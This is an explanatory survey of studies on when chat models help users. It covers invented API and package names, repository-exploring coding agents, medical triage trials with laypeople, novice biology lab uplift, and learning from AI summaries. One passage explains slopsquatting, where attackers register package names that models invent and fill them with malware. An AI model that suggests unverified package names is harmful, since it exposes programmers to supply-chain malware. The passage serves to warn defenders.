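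Models also invent names when they try to use a replacement function. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) gave two older open models 51 pieces of Android code with deprecated calls and told them which replacement to use. In an audio example, the model called `setStreamType` on an object that has no such function and used a setting, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that does not exist. A correct version could have used `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`.

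Such mistakes appeared in 26 of Qwen2.5's 51 answers and 21 of Codestral's 51. These rates are weak evidence about current models, but the example shows how small the difference between working and broken code can be. On an automatic measure of similarity to the correct code, Qwen2.5's answers with invented names had a median score of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for its other answers.

Trying to compile the Android code, which means translating it into a form the device can run, would expose both mistakes in the audio example. So would checking the official reference, which lists every function and setting. Tileria and colleagues wrote a program that looks up each name in this reference. It caught 73% of the faulty answers from Qwen2.5 and 90% of those from Codestral, with no false alarms. GPT-5 mini, which they asked to do the same job without the reference, was less reliable. It caught 67%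 and 56% respectively, and between a third and a half of its alarms were false.

Invented package names are more dangerous because attackers can exploit them. A package is a library in the form that programmers download and install. Wang and colleagues list `azure_storage` as a name that models gave instead of the correct `azure-storage-blob`. If a name is unregistered, an attacker can register it, fill the package with malware and wait for programmers to follow a model's advice. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

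*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions by five 2026 models were for packages that don't exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore improved little on this measure. All five models had 104 invented names in common, which makes it easier for attackers to predict what a model will suggest. At least 23 of the suggested names had already been used for malware that the registries later removed.

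A programmer who checks only that a suggested package exists can still install the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the package names that small models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Some of the study's 300 prompts were deliberate bait, so the share may differ for ordinary requests. Copying the installation command from the library's official documentation is safer than searching the registry for the name a model gave.

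### Tools that open the repository

Many programmers now let coding agents search a repository, open its files and run commands. Stack Overflow found that 66% of AI users work with coding agents, slightly more than use chatbots (63%). An agent can correct some of the mistakes above. If it tries to install a version that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and can try another. But it gets no error when a deprecated function or a vulnerable version works.

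In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to the repository improves a language model's answers. They wrote 720 questions about 15 Python projects, based on the kinds of questions that developers ask in public discussions. On average, answering one requires information from about nine functions in three files. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers out of 100 by comparing them with reference answers that experts had checked.

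The table compares answers from memory with answers from three set-ups. In one, software retrieved overlapping passages of code, while the other two, OpenHands and SWE-agent, let the model explore the repository itself.

| Model | From memory | Retrieved passages | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 63.8 |
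| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.8 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 57.4 |

Every model did better with the code, and GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 gained most when they could explore it. Gemini did no better when exploring than when receiving passages. The small Qwen model did much worse with SWE-agent than with passages, perhaps because it was not good at planning a search.

The total scores make the answers from memory look better than they were, because correctness counted for only 20 of the 100 points, while relevance, clarity and coherence together counted for 60. From memory, GPT-5.1 scored 16.9 out of 20 for clarity but 9.6 for correctness. Using OpenHands raised its correctness score to 12.3 and lowered its clarity score to 15.6. Someone who doesn't know the project can judge an answer's clarity more easily than its correctness.

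Using OpenHands, the models scored lowest on questions about how the parts of a system fit together, averaging 61.8, and highest on questions about why the developers had chosen a particular design, averaging 71.5. Peng and colleagues think the models do well when comments and documentation state the answer in words. Another possible explanation is that a judge will accept a plausible reason for a design but can mark down a list of connected parts if any are missing.

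The questions were also unusually well informed, because a language model drafted them from the code and used the project's names. One was where in the `AxLine` class the code converts between two kinds of coordinates. A newcomer would not know that `AxLine` exists, and would more likely ask why a line appears in the wrong place. Using the project's names makes the right passages easier to find, so the results are closer to what an expert would get, and the gap between experts and newcomers has not been measured.

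Memorized answers may still have helped the models. They averaged 68.6 on 12 projects from a well-known older benchmark and 65.0 on three from a newer one, whose answers were less likely to be in the training data. The difference resembles the drop after the cutoff in StackRepoQA, but three projects is a small sample, and they could be harder.

Researchers have since made the tests and tools more demanding. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) leaves out questions that ordinary retrieval can answer and uses repositories whose code can be run, so a model has to explore. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) treats exploration as a planning problem. Its agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several paths and spends more effort on the promising ones. This could help when the first file the agent opens doesn't lead to the answer.

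### When to open the source instead

Alebachew and Peng's teams measured the quality of answers but not how long it would have taken programmers to find them without a model. A simple calculation shows when asking first is likely to save time. Suppose that asking takes *a* minutes, checking the answer takes *c*, and finding the answer in the source takes *r*. If the model is right with probability *p*, and a wrong answer means starting again with the source, asking first takes

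*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*r*

minutes on average. This is less than *r* only if *a* + *c* is less than *pr*.

For example, a programmer can find a function's default setting in the documentation in two minutes. Asking a model takes half a minute, but checking its answer against the same page takes another minute and a half. Even if the model is right 90% of the time, the 10% chance of needing a full two-minute lookup adds an average of 0.2 minutes. Asking first therefore takes 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.2 minutes on average, slightly longer than going straight to the documentation.

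Now suppose a fault involves several files and would take 40 minutes to trace by hand. The model takes three minutes to suggest a cause, the programmer takes ten to check it, and the suggestion is right 60% of the time. When it is wrong, the programmer still has to trace the fault by hand, so asking the model first takes an average of 3 + 10 + (0.4 × 40) = 29 minutes, which saves 11.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the check always catches a wrong answer. That assumption is realistic for someone who can read the code the model points to. A newcomer who can't may accept the wrong cause and spend an afternoon fixing something that wasn't broken.

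A programmer about to upgrade a library is also better off reading the change log than asking a model to recall what changed. The log lists the changes in each release between the old version and the new one, while a model answering from memory mixes in changes from earlier and later releases. An agent can read the log too, but if the log is short, a summary saves little time and might leave out the one change that matters. If a project is private and has no public documentation or discussion, a model has almost no information about it in memory and needs access to the code.

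Code often doesn't show why somebody wrote it in a particular way. If the comments and change history don't include the reason either, a model can only guess, and the programmer has to ask a colleague who was there.

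## Trials with people outside the field: medical questions and laboratory work

Most people who ask a chat model about stomach pain lack the background knowledge that mathematicians, physicists and programmers usually have when they ask about their own subjects, and they get no error message if the answer is wrong. Two randomised trials from February 2026 tested how much chat models help people without such knowledge. One gave members of the public medical scenarios, and the other put novices in a biology laboratory. Access to a chat model did not significantly improve the main result in either trial.

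### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 UK adults, recruited between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients at home with common conditions, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists defined the relevant conditions. Each scenario also included details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to decide what to mention.

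The team randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chat model: GPT-4o, Meta's open model Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it.

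The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, both alone and while talking to a participant, and how often it chose the right action alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone (%) | Relevant condition, in conversation (%) | Right action, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
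| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies a success rate a little under half. Participants who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chat models to friends and family for medical purposes.

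The drop from about 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. A response counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have named more when they answered alone. The gap was smaller for the course of action, where everyone gave a single answer. On that question, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it.

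### Where the knowledge was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations. That is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full scenario, and at least 34 points higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer. Incomplete questions can explain the first gap but not the second, larger one, because many participants had a correct suggestion on the screen and didn't use it.

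To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that user error seemed to cause about half of the mistakes. That figure probably comes from the 16 incomplete first messages, which may not all have led to mistakes in the final answer.

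In one conversation about the gallstones scenario, the participant told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains" that lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. According to Bean and colleagues, the participant had left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which may point towards gallstones. (The participant did at least call the pains severe.)

Some invented numbers show how much such details can matter. Suppose 100 people send this message, of whom 90 have indigestion and 10 have gallstones. "Indigestion" is then the best single answer, and the chance of gallstones is 10%. Now suppose that 60% of the people with gallstones feel the pain in the upper right of the abdomen, compared with 10% of those with indigestion. Among people who report pain there, 6 have gallstones and 9 have indigestion, so the chance of gallstones rises to

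6 / (6 + 9) = 40%.

If 70% of the gallstones group and 20% of the indigestion group also have repeated attacks, and the two details are independent within each group, the chance for someone who mentions both is

(6 × 0.7) / (6 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.2) = 4.2 / 6 = 70%.

Two facts made an unlikely diagnosis the most likely one. The participant could state them without medical vocabulary, but had to know that they mattered. Doctors ask patients about such facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what patients say and what a model needs. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

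The best-known pair of conversations in the trial concerns a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to the emergency room. Bean told reporters that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the different replies were partly a response to different information. GPT-4o's advice to the first participant was still poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

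Some failures had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. But some participants coped well with mistakes. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms in a kidney stone scenario, the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

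### Choosing from a mixed list

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Some participants made the choice harder by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model could suggest. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which was clever but gave the model less evidence to work with.

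In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chat models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. Laypeople also tended to have more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. These findings fit the Oxford result, but with so few raters they are only suggestive.

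Web search didn't solve the problem either. Command R+, which could search the web, mentioned relevant conditions slightly more often than the other two models, but its users did no better. One possible reason the control group did better, which Bean and colleagues didn't test, is that a web page about an illness describes its typical symptoms. Someone reading about gallstones learns where the pain usually is and can compare that with their own, whereas someone using a chat model has to mention the location unprompted.

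To test whether a chat model could stand in for the human participants, GPT-4o was given the patient's role, read each scenario and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success in a given scenario did not predict how well real people would do in it. Exam scores predicted users' results no better. In several scenarios, models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, while their users scored below 20%.

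The participants were paid £2.25 to role-play, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or think less clearly. The trial had no group of doctors using the same models, so it can't show how much better an expert user would have done. The full scenario, which doctors had written, was the closest thing to an expert's question.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants in the Oxford trial had one conversation about each problem, while novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had much longer to learn. Researchers worry that chat models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills, and this trial measured how much the models helped with practical work.

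In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no technical instruction. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using chat models. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

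The main measure was whether participants completed a sequence of three of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with chat models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had so few successes that it provides little evidence about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either, though the group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five.

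For a more sensitive analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that chat models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a moderate disadvantage, no effect, or more than a doubling of the success rate.

The clearest benefit was in getting started. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed 21 of them. This group also submitted its first requests for supplies sooner, but the requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

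Over the eight weeks, participants with chat models came to think the models helped less than they had believed in week 2, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Practice with the models doesn't seem to have helped much, since people who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed on the one task with enough successes to check.

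Hong and colleagues suggest that tests of biological knowledge overstate how useful models are to novices because experts write the questions in technical language. An expert can ask a targeted question, notice a bad answer and know what to ask next. This is plausible, but the trial included no experts. Novices with slightly more experience of biology didn't benefit significantly more from the models, though the range of experience in the trial was too narrow to infer much about experts.

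### When less skilled people gain a great deal

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a very different result for biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with chat models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with chat models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results for comparison.

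However, those experts had only the internet. The study therefore shows that a chat model can more than make up for missing training on such problems, but it does not show that novices get better answers from a model than experts would. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so here too users did not get everything the models could provide.

People with partial training can also gain a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a chat model chose the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model and none of the others chose the correct diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026)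 describes AI help as an "equalizer" for five junior specialists, especially for rare diseases, where doctors without help were least accurate. But the specialists sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion from the AI.

Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with the Oxford trial. The biology problems and the students' cases were already organised for someone to solve, so users had less need to work out which facts mattered, just as anyone could paste an Erdős problem into GPT-5. The Oxford participants had a written scenario too, but they often passed on only part of it, as a patient would. Medical students also know enough to compare a suggested diagnosis with the facts of a case, which the Oxford participants struggled to do. In the laboratory trial, a novice with correct instructions also had to carry them out by hand.

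A study's findings also depend on whether it measures improvement or final performance. Suppose a chat model raises a novice's accuracy from 20% to 60% and an expert's from 80% to 90%. The novice gains 40 percentage points and the expert only 10, but the novice is still wrong four times as often. So experts may still get the best results even when studies find that less skilled people gain the most.

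Even experts evidently find it hard to make full use of a model's correct suggestions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials with physicians. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. The second, from 2026, was more encouraging. AI help improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

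### Models that ask the questions

When a question is incomplete, a model can ask for the missing information. Bean argues that chat models should be responsible for doing this, as doctors are. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the Oxford trial, which it has since retired.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this approach. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chat model, assigned at random. In one version, the user decided what to say, as in an ordinary chat. The other four asked the user questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. In two of these, the questions followed the topics that doctors learn to ask about, and in the other two, the model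 chose the questions.

Breda and colleagues counted a list as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis the user said a healthcare provider had given them. The versions based on doctors' questions were accurate 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that was not significant. All four versions did significantly better than the ordinary chat.

The size of the improvement is less clear. Breda and colleagues report that the interviews were "27.57% higher" in accuracy on average. The interviews averaged about 75%, so the ordinary chat would have scored about 47% if the difference is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative. Either improvement would be substantial for a change that requires no new medical knowledge.

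Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some had already been diagnosed when they described their symptoms. People who know they have gallstones may describe the pain better. The test also scored only the model's list and didn't measure what users concluded from it. It shows that interviews can reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial, where participants left out important details, but it doesn't address the larger second loss. A list of five possible diagnoses may even make it harder for users to choose the right one.

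Most other studies of models that ask questions measure what people think of the conversation. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that people rated a model that asked for context first as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using an assistant that guided their preparation than after using a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the assistant's conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. Neither result shows that people made better medical decisions.

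Another approach is to teach users to ask better questions. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that prompts people to make vague requests for help more specific. People who used it asked more specific questions than a comparison group in the first two tasks. In the third, 43.7% of their questions were specific, compared with 32.1% in the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how well the habit lasts.

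Better questions also can't help where the model itself gives poor advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures are partly due to how researchers put the questions, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

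None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial with 2026 models, so it is not known whether ordinary users now make better medical decisions with a chat model than without one. The closest in design is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It enrolled 6,360 people to compare DeepSeek with a search engine and finished in July 2025.

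### When questions make people less careful

Clarifying questions can also make users less careful about the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, if someone needed a smart lock installed within a week and said they wanted to fit it themselves, the assistant might recommend a self-install lock that would arrive too late.

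People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the answer, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the wrong ones (52% compared with 39%). They accepted 60% of the wrong answers when the mistake concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere, perhaps because they felt that the assistant had already dealt with that part.

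The experiment kept the number of wrong answers the same in both groups, but in real use good questions should reduce it. If a share *w* of answers is wrong without questions and a share *v* with them, the acceptance rates in the experiment imply that users accept wrong answers in 0.39*w* and 0.52*v* of cases, respectively. Questions therefore reduce accepted mistakes only if *v* is less than 0.39/0.52 = 0.75 times *w*, which means they have to prevent more than a quarter of the wrong answers to outweigh the reduced checking.

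The interviews in Breda and colleagues' study would pass this test. The share of lists without the right diagnosis fell by roughly 40% or 50%, from either 41% or 53% to about 25%, depending on how one reads the reported improvement. This comparison assumes that people check medical advice about as carefully as a recommendation for earbuds. They may check it more carefully, but the Oxford participants' choices suggest that many would still have trouble spotting the mistake.

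## What people learn from AI summaries and from web pages

When people want to understand a subject rather than get an answer to act on, the effort of reading several web pages may itself be useful. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published in 2025 as *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Participants learned about an everyday topic from either a model's summary or web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who read summaries wrote shorter advice that varied less from person to person, and recipients were less likely to adopt it.

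### Advice for a friend

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group researched the subject with Google and the other with ChatGPT. A later experiment, about leading a healthier life, compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the links. Other participants then rated the advice from that experiment.

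Melumad and Yun compared the advice participants wrote by its length, how much the pieces resembled one another and how unusual their content was. They also used human judges and participants' own reports. People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it.

ChatGPT might have offered less information than the web pages, so Melumad and Yun ran a version with the same facts in both. Each of 1,979 people typed one query about gardening, but everyone received the same information whatever they typed, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary group still had shallower knowledge. Melumad and Yun argue that this is because people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine the information themselves. Links also let people open different pages,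 which could make their advice more varied even if they didn't understand gardening any better.

Adding links to the summary did not help. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, about 800 people in an experiment used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked a link. Even if clicking had fully made up for the loss, the average gap would have shrunk by only about a quarter, so reading the sources might still help a lot. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News Explores that following the links or checking the facts would provide some of the benefits of a web search.

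These experiments are good evidence that people put in less effort and have less to say after reading a summary. They are weaker evidence that people understand less, because someone can know a subject and still write only three sentences about it, especially when their pay doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. The effect still appeared, however, when the topics mattered to participants personally.

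Recipients' ratings also can't show whether the advice was correct. An unusual tip may impress readers even if following it would kill their tomatoes, and they may see little new in sound advice such as "choose a sunny spot and water regularly".

### Counting the claims in 1.7 million replies

People may also write similar advice because they get similar information from models. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the range of claims in replies from 27 models with the range in simple web search results. They chose 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, and put each into 200 request templates, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Each model answered both from memory and with passages from web pages.

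Another language model broke the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million claims. Software then grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. To compare the replies with search, the team typed only the topic's name into Google and processed up to 40 of the top pages in the same way.

Counting the groups would be a poor measure of range, because a model that repeats one claim constantly and makes 50 others once each would score the same as a model that makes all 51 equally often. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*, the score is

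*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Suppose a model makes four different claims about the Berlin Wall. If each accounts for a quarter of the total, the score is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the score is

exp(−0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = exp(0.94), or about 2.6.

The second model is only as varied as one that makes 2.6 claims equally often.

Larger samples contain more rare claims, so the team also estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the source's claims it had captured. Coverage is roughly one minus the share of claims that appear only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims appear once, coverage is about 80%. The team then trimmed the models' samples to equal coverage. The web pages generally had lower coverage than the models, so the web pages' score is a minimum.

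Search scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621, about 16% lower. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that the best chatbot "trails" by nearly 19%, but that figure is the gap as a percentage of GPT-5's score (18.7%).

Most models were much further behind. Wright and colleagues estimated that the average model scored about 940 from memory, less than a third of the score for search. Adding passages from the top 20 search results raised the average to about 1,600, roughly half the score for search.

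Newer models had a wider range than older ones in three of the four families tested, with Alibaba's Qwen the exception. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. The study includes no models from 2026, so the best current models may now match this modest search baseline. However, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested frontier models in two domains and found that they still often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard one.

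The range of information in a model's replies also depends on whose account of a topic it gives. For five of eight countries, the replies reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language. Retrieved passages widened this range more for topics about the United States than for topics about many other countries, probably because the searches, which were run from the US, found more varied pages about it.

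### What a newcomer doesn't know to ask for

The most common claims in the replies were broad facts about the topic. A beginner who asks how to start a vegetable garden will probably read about sun, soil and water, as most other beginners do. An experienced gardener can ask how to keep clubroot, a soil disease, away from next year's cabbages, and a reply about sun and water wouldn't answer that question. The beginner can't ask about clubroot by name but might come across it on a web page about cabbages.

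This would explain why the same model can seem generic to a newcomer and detailed to an expert, but neither study tested it directly. Wright and colleagues used only general requests, so their scores measure what models include in answers to those requests, not what they can provide when someone asks for a detail. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models store nearly all the facts in their test but often fail to recall them, which suggests that a specific question could retrieve many of the facts that general requests miss. Melumad and Yun's participants researched everyday topics. The experiment with identical facts shows that a narrow range of claims is not the only reason for thin advice.

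Knowing the right words helps with search engines too. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, cite earlier research in which people who used more technical terms in their web searches tended to learn more. *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* mentions a study in which students who knew little about a topic at the start learned less with language models than students who knew more. To find out whether language models widen this gap, researchers would have to measure the gap among similar students using a search engine and compare the two.

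The scores also describe what a whole population could read, since nobody reads 200 replies or 40 web pages on one topic. Someone who opens a single page gets one author's selection, which may be narrower than a model's summary. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people's real browsing, found that using language models was associated with greater individual exploration. Curious people may adopt chat models sooner, but the finding doesn't support the idea that chat models confine each user to a few standard facts.

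### When a narrower answer is a better one

Wright and colleagues did not measure whether the claims were true. A web page that wrongly dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1988 adds to the range of claims just as a correct but little-known fact does. A model that leaves out the mistake therefore scores lower, even though its answer is better.

Small models scored about 400 points higher than large ones on average. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they say about a topic. But small models also tend to know less, and mistakes could plausibly explain part of their higher scores. If they make different mistakes in different replies, each mistake counts as another distinct claim.

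Level of detail also affects the score. "The wall fell in 1989" does not imply "the wall fell on 9 November 1989", so the method can count these as two claims. If forty web authors write at different levels of detail, their text will score as somewhat more varied without containing much more information.

Even so, errors probably don't explain the whole gap. The topics were well documented, and more factual errors are unlikely to explain why GPT-5 had a wider range than earlier OpenAI models. Kirsten and colleagues also define range in terms of valid answers and still found it narrow.

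How much a narrow answer matters depends on what the person wants. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad accepts that chat models are useful for quick factual questions. A missing argument matters more for someone deciding how to vote on a local issue than for someone checking when to plant beans.

### Studies that found no loss

People can learn basic facts better from AI summaries than from human-written texts. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 193 people read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 in either a GPT-4o summary or a text adapted from an expert blog post. About 1,900 others read about the strike and a student protest movement of 1968, from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia. In both studies, summary readers scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions. If scores followed a bell curve, the average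 summary reader would score higher than about 68% of the people who read the human-written text. The benefit held across levels of education and digital literacy.

In the first study, GPT-4o had the quiz questions and answers when it wrote its summary, which could have made the relevant facts easier to spot. The second study avoided most of this problem by using questions that readers could answer from any of the texts, and the effect was the same size. The GPT-4o texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read than the Wikipedia ones.

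These results are compatible with Melumad and Yun's. Karell and colleagues gave each person a finished text, so nobody had to find or combine sources, and they tested memory for a few facts immediately after reading. A clear summary may be the best way to learn the main facts but still leave people with little to say beyond those facts.

In *Search+Chat*, Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half used only a search engine, and the other half also had a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The group with the chatbot improved more on a test straight afterwards, but its improvement was smaller a week later.

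Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found almost no difference between search and chat in how many new arguments people learned or how critically they reasoned. They had 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 arguments they had not given before, compared with 2.58 for search users. The two groups' explanations of their own opinions scored 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4 for critical reasoning. Chatbot users spent 479 seconds on the research, compared with 329 for search users, whereas Melumad and Yun's summary readers spent less time than the people using links.

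This study can't rule out a modest loss, because its standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 0.4 fewer new arguments with the chatbot to 0.8 more. The topics may also have hidden a difference, since most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms, and 87% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 students learn how the internet works and how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. Students wrote richer queries to ChatGPT, often identifying what they didn't understand, but expert graders found no difference in essay quality between the two tools. A study this small would miss all but fairly large effects on learning.

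Broader evidence from education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that link language model use to moderate to large gains in achievement. These results are about models used in teaching, so they don't show that a student working alone learns more from a chat model than from web pages.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. For *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. They randomly assigned 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google without AI Overviews, but only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished. On the final test, ChatGPT users scored 11.62 out of 17 and Google users scored 12.86.

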